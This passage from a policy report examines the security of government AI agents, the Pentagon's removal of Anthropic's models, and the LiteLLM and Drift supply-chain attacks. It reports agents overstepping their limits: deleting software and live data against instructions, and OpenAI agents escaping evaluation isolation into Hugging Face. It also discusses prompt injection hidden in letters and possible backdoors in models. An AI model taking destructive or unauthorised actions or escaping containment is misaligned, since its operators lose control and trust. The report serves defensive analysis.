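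The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". On a strict reading, the benefits agency could not let an agent open a claimant's letter, even to sort it. That seems too cautious for an agent that can only attach one of ten topic labels. An agent that reads only public documents but can send email from a minister's account could do more harm. The benefits agency would do better to apply the rule to the combination of what an agent can read and what it can do, and above all to avoid giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

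The conflict is plainest in the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War and includes NSA, one of the six agencies. Since December 2025 the department has run GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. In early 2026 it added Agent Designer, which lets them build agents without writing code. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests that analysts use it to turn CUI images into memos and that comptrollers use it to analyse financial data. CUI is controlled unclassified information, which staff must protect even though it is not classified. The agents' security authorisation covers unclassified work, which can involve sensitive information.

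On the day the guidance came out, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks (*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*).

### The case for moving faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department's reasons in a 9 January memo (Department of War, 2026). He regards military AI as a race, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully pursue its operators' aims. The Decoder reports that the US Navy's AI strategy repeats the point.

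Hegseth ordered officials to remove "blockers", in which he included security authorisations, testing and certification. He created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. That schedule would make it hard to follow NSA's 2024 advice to evaluate every new version fully before it goes live. One of his projects, which is clearly not low-risk, would use agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

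Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told a conference that the military can no longer take five to ten years to bring in something new. Another Pentagon official, Glassman, linked the interest in agents to the loss of experienced staff through the government's resignation programme (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The most convincing case for speed comes from network defence. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office argues in GovCIO's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* that if attackers use agents, defenders will have to use the same tools to respond as quickly. The White House released President Trump's national cyber strategy on 6 March, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). SecurityWeek quotes the strategy's promise to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI"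 for defending and disrupting networks.

This argument supports some uses of agents much better than others. A security agent that can disconnect a laptop that seems infected for an hour may stop an attack that a person would have reached too late, and staff can easily reconnect the laptop if the agent was wrong. Disconnecting a controller in a power plant is riskier, since operators may need to use it to intervene. The need for speed in network defence doesn't justify letting an agent approve payments, where a delay of a few hours does little harm.

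The agencies do not oppose agents. Britain's NCSC expects "significant benefits" from them in repetitive, well-understood and low-risk work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. But the agencies suggest that organisations first consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

### The agencies' reasons for caution

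Most of the harms described in the May guidance are hypothetical. For instance, an agent with orders to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require a restart. Reported incidents at companies show that the concern is realistic. Breaking Defense repeats a *Financial Times* account of an Amazon agent called Kiro, which reportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a piece of software was to delete it and start again. It did not have to ask permission, and the result was a 13-hour outage. Crowell & Moring describe a company whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, although its standing instructions prohibited destructive commands.

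Neither case involved an attacker. In both, the agent was able to delete something important, and in the second a written instruction failed to prevent it. This supports the agencies' preference for limits that an agent cannot override. A central access service that blocked any deletion a human had not approved would have stopped both agents, whatever their reasoning.

Pentagon officials reply that they have safeguards. Robert Malpass, another senior official in the AI office, praised its testing team for working on how to evaluate tasks that involve AI, and an unnamed official said the platform's authorisation shows that it meets rigorous security controls. But that authorisation does not show whether each agent that staff build on the platform has only the access it needs, and the procurement agent in the guidance could have run even on a secure platform.

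In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 24 July by repeating its advice to start with lower-risk uses and isolate agents. It also said that agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders.

The NCSC published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents of AI models acting without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this advice is interim and the NCSC is still writing formal guidance. According to ICAEW, the advice followed a report by the UK AI Security Institute. The NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy a task needs and, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* explains, to keep an emergency shutdown for agents that behave unexpectedly.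 The registry could provide this shutdown if every service checks it before answering an agent. Staff could then stop an agent almost everywhere by deleting a single entry, although any action it has already started may still finish.

Officials from several countries share the agencies' concern about timing. In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) expects agents to bring real value to public services but finds that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

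### Use of agents since May

GenAI.mil usage has clearly risen a great deal since December, when about 80,000 staff used such tools, but the later figures are imprecise and hard to reconcile. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that fewer than half of the department's staff were using AI and that the quality of their work was unproven. For the same month, The Decoder gives a figure of 1.5 million daily users, half the department's three million personnel. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, quotes an official who said in September that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. That makes 1.5 million daily users in June very unlikely, and the figure may have been a running total. Within days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure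 higher than Harper's all-time total.

These figures are all counts of people, many of whom may use only the chatbot. The best count of agents is still from mid-April, when staff had built 103,000 in less than five weeks and used them in 1.1 million sessions. On 1 May the department claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents, which would require either that staff built them much faster in those two weeks or that the department used a looser definition of an agent. The April figures average about 11 sessions per agent. Since popular agents account for thousands of sessions each, most of the others must have had very little use, and many are probably abandoned experiments. A registry check is meant to find these agents, because an abandoned one may still have access to files.

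There is much less evidence that organisations follow the guidance. It is voluntary, though Crowell & Moring think it may influence the security rules that the US government sets for AI suppliers. They also cite a finding by the research firm Gartner that only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for their agents. Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, so registries would have to be largely automated.

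Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents. His stated concern was a shortage of computing power, not security. The department also plans to extend its most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks, where every task is sensitive, so deployment there cannot start with non-sensitive ones.

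## Removing one supplier's models from the US government

Some of the new models on the Pentagon's classified networks replace Anthropic's model, Claude. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the classified networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Defense Department needed more than six months to replace Claude in its classified work.

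### The dispute and the order

In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

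Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. Trump then told agencies to stop using its products immediately, but gave those that already relied on them, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The department later limited this ban to work on defence contracts.

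The department argued that a private company should not restrict lawful military operations. In a memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

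The government did not rebut that evidence. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. Any supplier could do this, and tests can miss a backdoor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings it cannot inspect, so the disagreement was about whether it could trust the company.

### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation on 26 March. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the department free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism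 and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent authorised national-security uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as open in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely.

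The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Anthropic for now. Lin's August ruling protects the company's civilian work with a permanent injunction against the agencies that had acted on Trump's order, though those agencies may still choose another supplier for lawful reasons. The government had never cut its ties with Anthropic completely. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports cited in the ruling.

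### Deadlines and progress

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent a memo in early March giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's models. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that they were to start with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

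Davies issued a second memo on 2 April, a week after the first injunction. It was almost identical but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, and it restarted the 180 days. The table uses dates from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Instruction | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
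| First memo, early March | 2 September |
| Second memo, 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors, 9 July | 1 September |

The department may have been able to continue because the injunction covered only one designation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense in March that lawyers disagreed about whether the injunction affected the other.

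Passing the order down took much of the 180 days. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long. By the time its research laboratory sent contractors the July notice, 98 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier. Contractors had until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, and another month to remove them.

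On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He also claimed that all the work on Maven, Palantir's military software, had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not explain how he measured the 90%, and he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. The removal was still under way when the appeals court ruled two weeks later.

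Many civilian agencies cut off access within hours or days. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Blocking a model is much quicker than replacing it, because blocking only removes staff's access. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

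### Uses that a list of contracts misses

An agency can buy a model directly, access it through a cloud company or receive it inside a contractor's product. The Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. FedScoop found a civilian example at Customs and Border Protection, where Anthropic was one of several suppliers behind a document-summarising tool.

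Suppose the British benefits agency had to find every use of one company's models. The table describes three invented applications that use them.

| Question | Coding assistant | Document assistant | Letter sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the model's maker? | The agency | The cloud host | A subcontractor |
| Where does the model run? | On the maker's computers | In the agency's cloud account | In the subcontractor's cloud account |
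| What data reaches it? | Program code | Benefit rules and claimants' letters | Scanned letters, including health details |
| Where do copies remain? | The maker's logs | The agency's logs and document store | The contractor's and subcontractor's logs |
| Who can switch the model? | The agency | The agency | The contractor or subcontractor |

A search of the agency's contracts for the maker's name would find only the coding assistant, which handles the least sensitive data. Network logs would not reveal the letter sorter's model either. The inventory needs a separate entry for each application to show where the model runs and on what data. Each entry needs to include answers to all five questions, the model's exact version, and the name of someone who can confirm the answers.

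The version matters because two versions of a model can behave differently. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with agency staff and outside partners to fix the problem. An inventory entry that said only "Claude" would not have helped staff find the cause.

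Contractors may not know which models their products use. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by Taft, a law firm that advises contractors, discusses the possibility that a contractor's suppliers have embedded Anthropic's technology. The benefits agency could require each contractor to name the models in its product, obtain the same information from subcontractors, and give notice before changing a model. The agency could then test the inventory by picking a model maker and giving contractors a day to identify every application that uses its models.

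The Pentagon's order was harder to follow because some products had been built with Claude's help but contained no Claude model. The Star reported that contractors may struggle to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic, and quoted a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests". An agency planning for continuity can usually ignore this kind of use, because a program that Claude helped write will still run if Claude becomes unavailable.

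### Replacing a model step by step

Suppose the benefits agency finds the letter sorter and takes over replacing its model. The model assigns each letter a topic and an urgency score from 0 to 1, and staff immediately read any letter that scores above 0.80.

The agency first tests a candidate model on the task itself, for example by comparing its results with the old model's on 1,000 past letters with known correct answers. The Defense Department and its cloud providers tested Claude in a similar way, using prompts that imitated real work and comparing its responses with other models' results and human answers. The benefits agency should also repeat its prompt injection tests.

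Next, staff rewrite the standing instructions, which often correct for the old model's habits. For example, the agency may have told the old model not to treat every mention of a doctor as urgent. A new model might follow that instruction too literally and overlook a serious illness. The new model may also format its answers differently. If it writes "90%" where the old one wrote "0.90", the software that reads the scores could reject the answer or misfile the letter. Staff have to rerun the tests after each change.

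They then recalibrate the filters and alert thresholds. In this invented example, 50 of the 1,000 test letters are urgent.

| Model and threshold | Letters flagged | Urgent letters found |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.80 | 60 | 45 |
| New model, 0.80 | 140 | 47 |
| New model, 0.90 | 65 | 46 |

The new model is slightly better at finding urgent letters, but it generally gives higher scores. If the agency received 25,000 letters a day and kept the old threshold, the number that staff had to read immediately would rise from 1,500 to 3,500. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would reduce that number to 1,625. Security alerts need similar adjustment. For instance, an alert for unusually long answers could go off constantly if the new model writes more than the old one.

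A new model can also require a new security authorisation, since claimants' data may go to a different company and different computers. This could be the slowest step. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. That clearance covered the company, not one system, so it is only a rough guide to how long a new supplier might wait. The benefits agency would save much of this time by choosing a model that its existing cloud host already offers in an approved environment.

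The agency must then decide which stored logs to keep as official records and ask the old supplier to delete the rest, including backups. If the old supplier's software converted documents into lists of numbers for retrieval, the agency will usually have to convert them all again, because another company's software represents meaning differently. For a store the size of GOV.UK Chat's, that would mean converting about 700,000 passages. The agency also cannot transfer what a fine-tuned model learned to the new model, but it can reuse the training examples if it kept them.

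Finally, the agency can run both models on the same letters for a few weeks while staff act only on the old one's results. Once the new model performs well enough, the agency switches over and cancels the old model's access keys. This requires the old supplier to stay available, so Trump's phase-out probably made the change safer. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) notes that Hegseth did not explain why a supply chain risk could stay on classified networks for six more months. The likely reason is continuity, since CBS News' sources said the military was using Claude in the war on Iran at the time.

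### Reported disruption and costs

The reports give far more dates than cost figures. Michael described the change as "great" but did not give a price. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. He gave no test results, so it is unclear whether the replacements make fewer mistakes.

Contractors described more disruption. Trade associations told Lin's court that the government's actions had caused contract terminations, disrupted workflows and forced some members to re-engineer their products. One company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The associations supported Anthropic's case, but their account is plausible because companies had to change products without clear guidance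 on what the ban covered.

### Nineteen days without the newest models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models. It may have done this instead of blocking only foreigners because it had no obvious quick way to check every user's nationality.

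In late June, the government allowed Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Customers had no phase-out period this time. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Departments that used the models may therefore have had no more warning than companies did.

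The two orders require different backups. In June, an agency could have returned to an older Claude model, because the controls covered only the newest ones. GOV.UK Chat's Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was not covered. Trump's order in February covered all of Anthropic's technology, so an older Claude model would not have worked as a backup.

A second American supplier would have helped in February but might not have been enough in June. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI's older models were still available, but an agency that needed the best performance might have been unable to use the newest models from either company. Agencies outside the United States are more exposed to this risk because one government can restrict several of their suppliers at once. They could keep an open-weight model on their own computers, where a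 supplier cannot withdraw it remotely.

### GenAI.mil and the work of securing several models

Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading supplier can change within weeks. The Pentagon now wants several models for both classified and unclassified work. GenAI.mil, its main platform for unclassified work, recently added government versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The classified networks use different suppliers, security levels and installation methods, so a backup on GenAI.mil cannot help an analyst whose documents must stay on a secret network.

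GenAI.mil is also less connected to daily work than commercial products are. One official told Vincent that the platform had no programming interface, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let the official build agents. The last complaint conflicts with the department's introduction of Agent Designer, so access to that tool may vary. The official claimed to do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took four hours on government systems.

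These limits make it easier to change models. A person who types questions into a chat window can choose another model from a menu and judge its answers, but an application that sends thousands of requests through a programming interface needs most of the replacement steps described for the letter sorter. If the Pentagon adds the features its staff want, it will also create more dependencies that another removal order would disrupt.

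Keeping several models ready takes a lot of testing because each application has to work safely with each model. An agency with 40 applications and one model has 40 combinations to test. With three models it has 120, and if each supplier releases four new versions a year, the agency has to run 480 evaluations a year instead of 160. A rushed evaluation may miss a weakness that an attacker can use. Each extra supplier that handles live data also adds more logs, staff and access keys to protect.

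Most applications do not need that much protection. The benefits agency's staff could search the rules by hand for a few weeks, but a long delay in finding urgent letters could harm claimants. If five of the 40 applications were that important, the agency could test one backup model for each, adding only five combinations. It could test with artificial letters and send real ones to the backup only in an emergency, so the second supplier would not normally hold claimants' data.

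The backup should not share the main model's points of failure. Models from two companies can still fail together if they run in the same cloud account or behind the same gateway. The agency would also need to practise switching to the backup, perhaps twice a year, by using it to process a day's letters. An untested backup could have outdated instructions, an expired access key or a threshold that sends 2,000 extra letters to staff on the first morning.

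## Attacks through services that connect several models and clouds

An organisation that keeps backup models often reaches them all through a model gateway, which makes the gateway an attractive target. Attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, in March 2026 and again in October. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies.

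### Why organisations use a gateway

Each model company has its own programming interface, keys and bills. A gateway accepts requests from applications in a single format, translates them and adds the right key, so each team doesn't have to write code for every interface and store a copy of every key. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) mentions budgets and logging as other reasons to use one. A gateway is also a convenient place for filters, because all the traffic passes through it.

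As KIberblick points out, this is also why the gateway holds the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI systems. Its logs can contain credentials too. LiteLLM found that responses from the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes included a user's access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code (Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). A gateway that logged those responses would have stored a working credential.

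### The malicious releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is both a gateway that organisations run as a server and a library that developers use in their own Python programs. Developers usually download the library from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC.

The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, and attackers had already compromised the scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every stage of the build shared one environment, which also contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The altered scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's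 source code.

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program loaded the gateway component, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even during installation. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware looked for: cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and environment variables, where programs often keep secrets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

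A mistake by the attackers exposed the theft. Version 1.82.8 kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, which led an engineer there to investigate. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how an add-on in a code editor had installed that version automatically.

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because it runs the site, and the first user report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, according to its records. An organisation that checked only the first 46 minutes of its logs could wrongly conclude that it was safe. LiteLLM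 itself advises checking installations up to 16:00 UTC.

### Who lost data in March

The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway. The image used fixed versions of its components, so it did not fetch the malicious versions. The attack therefore mainly threatened developers' computers and automated build systems. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depended on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version.

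The number of victims is uncertain. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK cautioned that it had reconstructed these figures and that others needed to verify them. Markovic reports that another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that attackers entered that company's systems.

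One confirmed victim is Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune (2026)). Mercor called itself one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The Next Web (2026) puts Mercor's loss at about four terabytes, including source code, recorded interviews and identity documents, and possibly the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Those details come from court filings and the hackers' own claims. These accounts name only companies as victims, but a government gateway would hold the same kinds of keys.

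### A second attack through the official release system

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, began signing its Docker images and adopted short-lived publishing credentials. On 21 October, an attacker nevertheless released a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the official system. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's final account:

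1. On 27 May, staff accidentally published the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. They removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took the GitHub token of the account's owner. The agents only needed to propose code changes, but this token controlled all the company's code.
3. The attacker used the owner's access to steal two engineers' tokens.
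4. The attacker made the release system fetch a malicious package, then used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

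The package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time the official Docker images also contained the malware, including those with general labels such as "latest". The malware also read the model companies' keys from the gateway's database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen AWS credentials. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remained unidentified.

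### Access tokens stolen from Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies can connect it to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. The connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another without the user's password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that an attacker used stolen tokens to enter companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August.

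The attacker counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in each system, then exported large volumes of data. One query requested up to 10,000 cases. The attacker then searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Customers sometimes include credentials in support cases when they report a fault, and a password found there could let the attacker into a second cloud that had no connection to Drift.

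On 28 August, Google announced that the theft went beyond Salesforce. The attacker had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number in the hundreds.

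Google's report describes how customers could confirm the theft, but not how anyone first noticed it. The attacker had deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained. Customers could search them for unusual activity by Drift's account, unfamiliar software names and connections from the anonymity network Tor. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft.

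The attacker used the tokens to access the data directly and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. This did not require tricking Drift's model, so defences against prompt injection would have made no difference.

### Twelve routes to four models

Runtime controls are harder to keep consistent across several clouds. If the benefits agency uses four models and each is available on three clouds, a request can take up to 12 routes. The table shows how invented clouds might handle the same request.

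| Setting | Cloud A | Cloud B | Cloud C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention of text | 90 days | 30 days | None |
| Region | London | Dublin | London, or Frankfurt when busy |
| Injection filter | Version 3 | Version 5 | The agency's own |
| Identity in the log | Caseworker | Gateway's account | Application's key |
| Log format | One line per request, UK time | One record per model call, UTC | Daily totals, UTC |

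Settings can also differ between models on the same cloud, so the agency may have 12 × 5 = 60 settings to check. Any of them could change when a cloud company updates its service.

The differences matter most when a gateway redirects requests automatically. If Cloud A is busy, the gateway might send a claimant's letter to Dublin even though the agency has promised to keep it in London. A letter that one filter blocks might pass another, so an attacker who keeps sending the same letter may eventually reach the route with the weakest filter. The agency should therefore allow automatic switching only between routes that meet the same rules. Even if the gateway applies one filter to all 12 routes, the agency still depends on each cloud company to delete its own copy of a letter.

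### An investigation across two clouds

Suppose a claimant complains on 10 July that a letter the agency sent on 3 June revealed her new address to a former partner. The assistant drafted the letter, and investigators suspect the former partner hid an instruction in an earlier letter to the agency. The gateway runs in Cloud A and the model in Cloud B. The table shows the gateway's record and the closest matching record at the model host.

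| | Cloud A: gateway | Cloud B: model host |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 June, 10:04:12, UK summer time | 3 June, 09:04:13, UTC |
| User | Caseworker 118 | Gateway's account |
| Request number | A-771 | B-302 |
| Text | Not recorded | Deleted on 3 July |
| Filter result | Not recorded | Passed, version not recorded |

The two records are one second apart once adjusted for summer time. But the gateway sends about five requests a second, and the two clouds' clocks may differ by up to two seconds. About 20 of Cloud B's records could therefore match, and none includes the caseworker's name. The request can't be traced further because each cloud gave it a different number.

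Even with the right record, investigators could not read the text the model received, because Cloud B deleted it a week before the complaint. They could repeat the request, but the document store may have changed since June.

A common log format would fix part of this. The application would give each request one identifier, and every service would record it with the time in UTC, the user, the versions of the model and filter, and references to the retrieved documents. Investigators could then match the records immediately and open the suspect letter in the case files. This works only if each cloud company accepts the agency's identifier, and it cannot restore deleted text. The agency could keep the identifiers and document references for a year but delete the text much sooner.

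### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Organisations can avoid many malicious releases by not installing new releases automatically. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package. It estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack fetched the latest version because nothing pinned them to an older one. PyPI also recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing a new release. Either measure would have kept out the malicious PyPI packages in both attacks, since all of them were gone within three hours.

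Both measures also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises organisations to let urgent fixes skip the waiting period. The delay is becoming more dangerous because, according to LiteLLM (2026), attackers with AI agents can use a published fix as a guide to attacking anyone who hasn't installed it. For this reason, LiteLLM announced in October that a private registry would provide fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before their public release. An agency that pins its software versions therefore needs staff who can test and install an urgent update within hours, and a bill of materials showing where the old version is running.

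Signatures help less when an attacker controls the release system. After the March attack, FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that ties uploads to a project's official release system, would have prevented it. LiteLLM adopted the feature, but in October the attacker took over the release system. KIberblick reports that the system built and signed the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have had no reason to suspect it.

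### Short-lived credentials

The key that LiteLLM exposed in May still worked 136 days later. If it had expired after 30 days, it would have been useless to the October attacker. Many stolen AWS credentials would also have been useless if they had expired within an hour, because the first known tests came several hours after the malware's release.

But the October malware also installed a back door and requested temporary credentials from the cloud on behalf of the infected machine, so an attacker with continuing access could keep requesting new ones. The Drift thief could do something similar with stolen refresh tokens, which a service uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Short credential lifetimes therefore work best against a thief who has copied a credential and lost access to its source. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the theft and revoke the machine's access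 or the refresh token.

### Limits outside the model

The system that holds the data can limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. A sales chatbot rarely needs to export 10,000 support cases, so a customer could have given Drift's account much narrower access. The benefits case database could limit the agency's assistant to 50 files an hour. A thief would then need 200 hours, or more than eight days, to copy 10,000 files. The Drift theft lasted at least ten days, long enough to copy that many files even under the limit, so the agency would also need an alert when the assistant kept reaching it.

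Network rules could have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out what it stole. A gateway needs to contact only a few model hosts and internal services, so administrators can block every other destination, including lookalike domains. This seems particularly useful because it would have worked in both attacks without anyone recognising the malware. However, an approved service can still pass data on to an attacker, as EchoLeak shows. The March attack also mainly threatened developers' computers, where the rule is much harder to apply because they need to reach many more sites.

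### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program on protected hardware that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the cloud company's administrators should not be able to read it. Before sending data, the customer asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that includes a hash of the running software. If the hash matches a version the customer has approved, the customer releases the key that decrypts the data. An agency could require this check on each of its clouds. Gekker and colleagues note that the technique can also protect a model's weights and code.

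Protected hardware does not protect data from the approved program. If the agency had approved LiteLLM 1.107.0 and run it in protected hardware, the hash would have matched the official release, and the malware could still have read every key. The Drift tokens would also have worked, because Salesforce would have decrypted the records for any request with a valid token.

Confidential computing also conflicts with some uses of a gateway. The application could encrypt each letter so that only the model's protected hardware could decrypt it. A compromised gateway could then not expose the text, but the gateway could no longer filter or log it either. For medical letters, the agency could move the filter into the application and use the gateway only to route requests, but it would then have to maintain a filter in every application that handles them.

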